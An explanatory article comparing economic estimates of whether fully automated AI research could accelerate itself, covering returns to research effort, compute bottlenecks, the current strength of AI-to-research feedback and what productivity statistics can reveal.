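The pooled estimate of efficiency growth is 0.92 a year. Tadepalli divides it by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. This measure of research effort excludes growth in computing power. Dividing by Ho and Whitfill's 1.15 instead would give an r of 0.80.

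### Estimating r from published papers

In a second method, Ho and Whitfill measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models by counting papers in OpenAlex, a public database of academic literature. They take the speed of progress in each field from earlier studies. They start with a wide range of possible values for λ and β, then give more weight to the combinations that reproduce the observed progress.

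Older estimates used similar data. Eth and Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought compared how fast software and research effort had doubled in several fields. Later that year, Davidson and Houlden published an estimate based on computer vision. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had studied computer chess in 2024. Chess programs have ratings for each year, so the data show how progress varied over time, while studies of the other fields give only an average growth rate.

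| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
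| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, company data | Language models | 0.96 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges come from different methods, so they are not strictly comparable. Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for language models are more informative, because they differ by a factor of two when only the measure of research changes.

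Neither measure is good. A count of language papers leaves out relevant research from other fields, such as the computer vision work that largely produced the "residual connections" used in language models. Company data exclude academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than research in AI companies, so including it would probably raise r. They also mention the counterargument that outside discoveries may contribute little because they often fail at the scale of leading models.

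### How λ can exceed 1

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields. Ho and Whitfill call λ values above 1 unrealistic, and Tadepalli's model rules them out. Such values are possible, though, because a large group of researchers can sometimes do what no small group could.

Ho and Whitfill attribute the high values to the data. As with the national productivity data, average growth rates provide little information about λ and β separately, so the individual values depend heavily on the range the researchers started with. They hope the estimate of the ratio is still reasonable.

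A poor measure of research effort can also inflate the estimate of λ. Suppose that each paper requires more computing power than the one before, so that true research effort grows 1.5 times as fast as the number of papers. A true λ of 0.93 would then be estimated as 1.40. This would be a serious error, because β would stay at 1.01 and the true r would be 0.92 instead of 1.39. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Computing power and software improved together, so estimates of r may attribute to software some gains that needed more computing power.

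### Tenfold acceleration in 17 months

The same averages lie behind Chan and colleagues' estimate of how soon fully automated research would become ten times as fast. With a λ − β of 0.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and a tenfold increase in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and start with a doubling time of 4.5 months:

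4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation uses the difference between λ and β, which the data cannot determine. In the table, only λ changes, while r stays at 1.39 and the first doubling stays at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
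|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

All three rows fit the historical growth rates equally well, so even a perfect estimate of r would leave the speed of acceleration quite uncertain.

The starting pace is uncertain too. The 4.5-month figure comes from a recent estimate of how fast software improves, but in Ho and Whitfill's company data, efficiency doubles about every 7.6 months. From that starting pace, the tenfold acceleration in the first row would take 29 months.

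For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 forecasting study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median AI expert put it at 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) put it at 8%. These forecasts allow for the possibility that AI will not take over research by then, whereas Chan and colleagues assume that it already has.

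### If experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If computing power is fixed, a huge increase in AI researchers may not bring a comparable increase in experiments.

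*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power. The method relies on price changes, since companies should buy more computing power per researcher when it gets cheaper relative to salaries. If computing power per researcher rises by a larger percentage than its relative price falls, the elasticity of substitution is above 1, which means the two are good substitutes.

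Fitting the data to two models gives opposite results. In the first, the relevant input is the total computing power available for experiments, and researchers can replace it fairly easily. In the second, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers and computing power are then strong complements, and full automation would not produce an explosion at any estimated value of β.

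More efficient algorithms may not solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed to train leading models as well as to run experiments. If developers use the saved compute to train better models, and experiments must be a fixed fraction of those models' size, developers can run no more experiments than before. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and may get better at it. Nobody yet has enough data to tell which of the two economic models is closer to the truth.

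Ho and Whitfill also work out an intermediate case where the elasticity of substitution is 1. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, 1% more AI researchers raise research effort by only a third of a percent, so all the estimates of r drop by two thirds. Even the highest, 1.89 for language models, falls to 0.63. Extra researchers would always help in this case, but progress would slow down.

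The historical record may also overstate how much algorithms can improve without more computing power. Tadepalli cites experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who removed individual innovations from language models and measured the loss. The researchers account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes that help large models more than small ones contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves only a 2.6-fold gain that is independent of scale. If progress with fixed computing power were that slow, r would be about 0.1.

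That would probably be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. With fixed computing power, they would have had more reason to look for other improvements.

Experiments could settle some of this. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

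### How strong the feedback is now

Chan and colleagues' calculation describes what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for progress to accelerate even if staff and computing power stayed constant.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. In their calibration, capability rises by 6.5 points when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, so one extra point requires an efficiency gain of 1/6.5, or about 15%. They also assume r is 1, since efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Each extra point therefore requires about 15% more research effort.

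These numbers imply that progress can sustain its own acceleration if one more point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive, because the extra research then eventually adds at least one further point. If the gain is smaller, each round of feedback is weaker than the last.

The paper roughly estimates the actual gain by comparing two versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point, or about 9%, which is below the threshold.

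The 9% figure looks too high for several reasons. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research also speeds up less than engineers' own tasks do, because it needs experiments as well as engineering.

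However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the last eight points had brought the entire fourfold gain and the first eight none, the recent gain would be 19% per point. The latest gain could therefore be above 15% even though the average is below it.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year with the same research effort, r would be 2.1 and the threshold only 7%. If it grew 2.5-fold, the threshold would be 18%. The calibration shows which measurements we need, but we can't conclude from it with much confidence that the loop is still too weak.

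Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the gain, which does not rely on surveys. It multiplies the increase in AI labour that one more point is worth by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that a point is worth between 15% and 30% more AI labour. For the gain to reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of all research spending if a point is worth 30%, and all of it if a point is worth 15%.

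No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting level we don't know whether it is now 1% or 50%. A single published figure could narrow the range considerably.

### Why the two calculations give different answers

Chan and colleagues' r of about 1.4 and Cunningham and colleagues' 9% describe different degrees of automation. They therefore need not conflict, even though the first seems to suggest that progress should accelerate and the second that it should not.

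Chan and colleagues assume that, under full automation, 15% better algorithms are equivalent to 15% more researchers. One point on the index corresponds to about 15% better algorithms, so it would then raise research effort by about 15%. At today's 9%, the feedback from capability to research would be a little over half as strong as under full automation.

| | Feedback at today's estimated strength | Feedback under full automation |
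|---|---|---|
| With an r of 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 0.56 | 1 |
| With an r of 1.39, as Chan and colleagues assume | 0.78 | 1.39 |

Progress accelerates by itself when the value is above 1. Both papers imply that the present loop is too weak for this, and they differ mainly on r. If r is 1, full automation only just brings the value to the threshold of 1.

Feedback below the threshold still amplifies research effort. At a strength of 0.56, 1% more effort from people or new chips eventually has the same effect as about 2.3% more would have without feedback, because each improvement in AI adds some further research.

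Both columns could be too optimistic if experiments remain a bottleneck. Suppose AI does all of researchers' work, but experiments still take up two thirds of research spending. By the spending-share method, an extra point would then raise research effort by only 5% to 10%, which is below the threshold. The 5% figure is also lower than today's rough estimate of 9%, which is another reason to doubt the fourfold gain in productivity.

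Tadepalli's model has separate conditions for efficiency and capability, and it covers the period between these two situations. The 1.07 in the first table is the return on the efficiency side.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. Both returns need to be above 1, and this method puts the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

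Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the figure depends on the chosen ranges and the model has no bottleneck from experiments. A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker side in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

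### Points, percentages and doublings

The 16-point difference between the two versions of Claude has no obvious meaning as a percentage. Progress at a constant number of points per year is a straight line on the index. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which turns the same progress into exponential growth and makes Opus 4.8 almost nine million times as capable as 3.7 Sonnet. The nine million figure has no significance, and the straight line does not show that AI progress is "only linear".

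Their 15% threshold does not depend on this choice. If they took the exponential of a tenth of the index instead, capability would respond one tenth as strongly to better algorithms, but research effort would respond ten times as strongly to capability, so the two changes would cancel out.

The same is true of the threshold for r. Suppose we replace A with its square. The growth rate of technology doubles, β falls from 1.01 to about 0.5, and λ stays the same, so λ divided by β doubles. But research effort is now proportional to the square root of the new A, which halves the feedback. The condition for acceleration doesn't change as long as we convert every part of the model. Tadepalli makes the same point in general terms, noting that the level of technology has no natural units, so data can identify only certain ratios of the parameters.

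The kind of growth depends on the scale used to measure progress. METR's time horizon grows exponentially when measured in hours and linearly when measured in doublings. In Tadepalli's calibration, each doubling also lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. After three doublings, the horizon is eight times as long and people's share of the work is down to about 7% of its earlier level. That share falls by less with each doubling as it approaches zero.

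A finite-time singularity remains under more changes of scale than exponential growth does. Ord checks for a singularity by adding up the time needed to pass through all levels of A, and relabelling the levels does not change when AI reaches them. For instance, the logarithm of a hyperbola rises much more slowly than the hyperbola itself but still becomes infinite on the same date. The singularity disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test.

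The time needed for a given advance is a better measure of acceleration than the shape of a capability curve, because it does not depend on the scale used to score systems. If developers took two years to get from one system to a better one, and AI could have done the same work in two months, research would have been twelve times as fast with AI, whatever scores the two systems received.

A curve can also mislead because it combines several causes. Suppose that each year algorithmic efficiency triples and the computing power used for training grows 4.5-fold, in line with the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use. The index then rises by about 17 points a year. Now suppose that AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, so efficiency grows ninefold a year, but computing power stops growing. The index would rise by only 14 points a year, so progress would appear to slow even though algorithms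 were improving twice as fast.

### What productivity statistics can show

Faster algorithmic progress raises economy-wide productivity only when businesses use the resulting systems to produce more from the same labour and capital. As a first approximation, the gain equals AI's share of business costs multiplied by the logarithm of the improvement in AI. In an invented example, firms spend 0.5% of their costs on AI services, and better algorithms cut the cost of those services by two thirds in a year. That is a threefold improvement, with a natural logarithm of 1.1, so total factor productivity would rise by about 0.55%. If algorithms then improved three times as fast, the gain would be about 1.6% a year.

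In practice, the effect could easily be smaller. Developers may use better algorithms to train more capable models instead of cutting prices, and those models may be much better at mathematics than at the work most firms do. If AI is a poor substitute for other inputs, its share of costs falls as it gets cheaper, which is what happened with computers.

Official figures show no acceleration so far, since American productivity growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its measured capabilities. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the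 next three years.

Executives may be poor judges of small changes, and their forecasts may not come true. Even if they do, the effect would be hard to see in national data. A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, much smaller than the recent swings in the annual figures. If ordinary fluctuations had a standard deviation of one point, it would take almost 20 years for an annual gain of this size to stand out clearly.

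GDP misses much of what users gain from AI chatbots, particularly when they use a free service at home. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn.

AI can also raise output per worker without raising total factor productivity by as much. When companies build data centres, each worker has more capital, and growth accounting attributes the extra output to that capital. A rise in labour productivity alone would therefore not show that technology was improving faster.

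Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration takes 17 months. If AI research did speed up that quickly, its effect on the economy might not appear in annual official statistics until the acceleration was almost over. Weak productivity growth is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed production, but it is of very little use for judging the pace of research inside AI companies.
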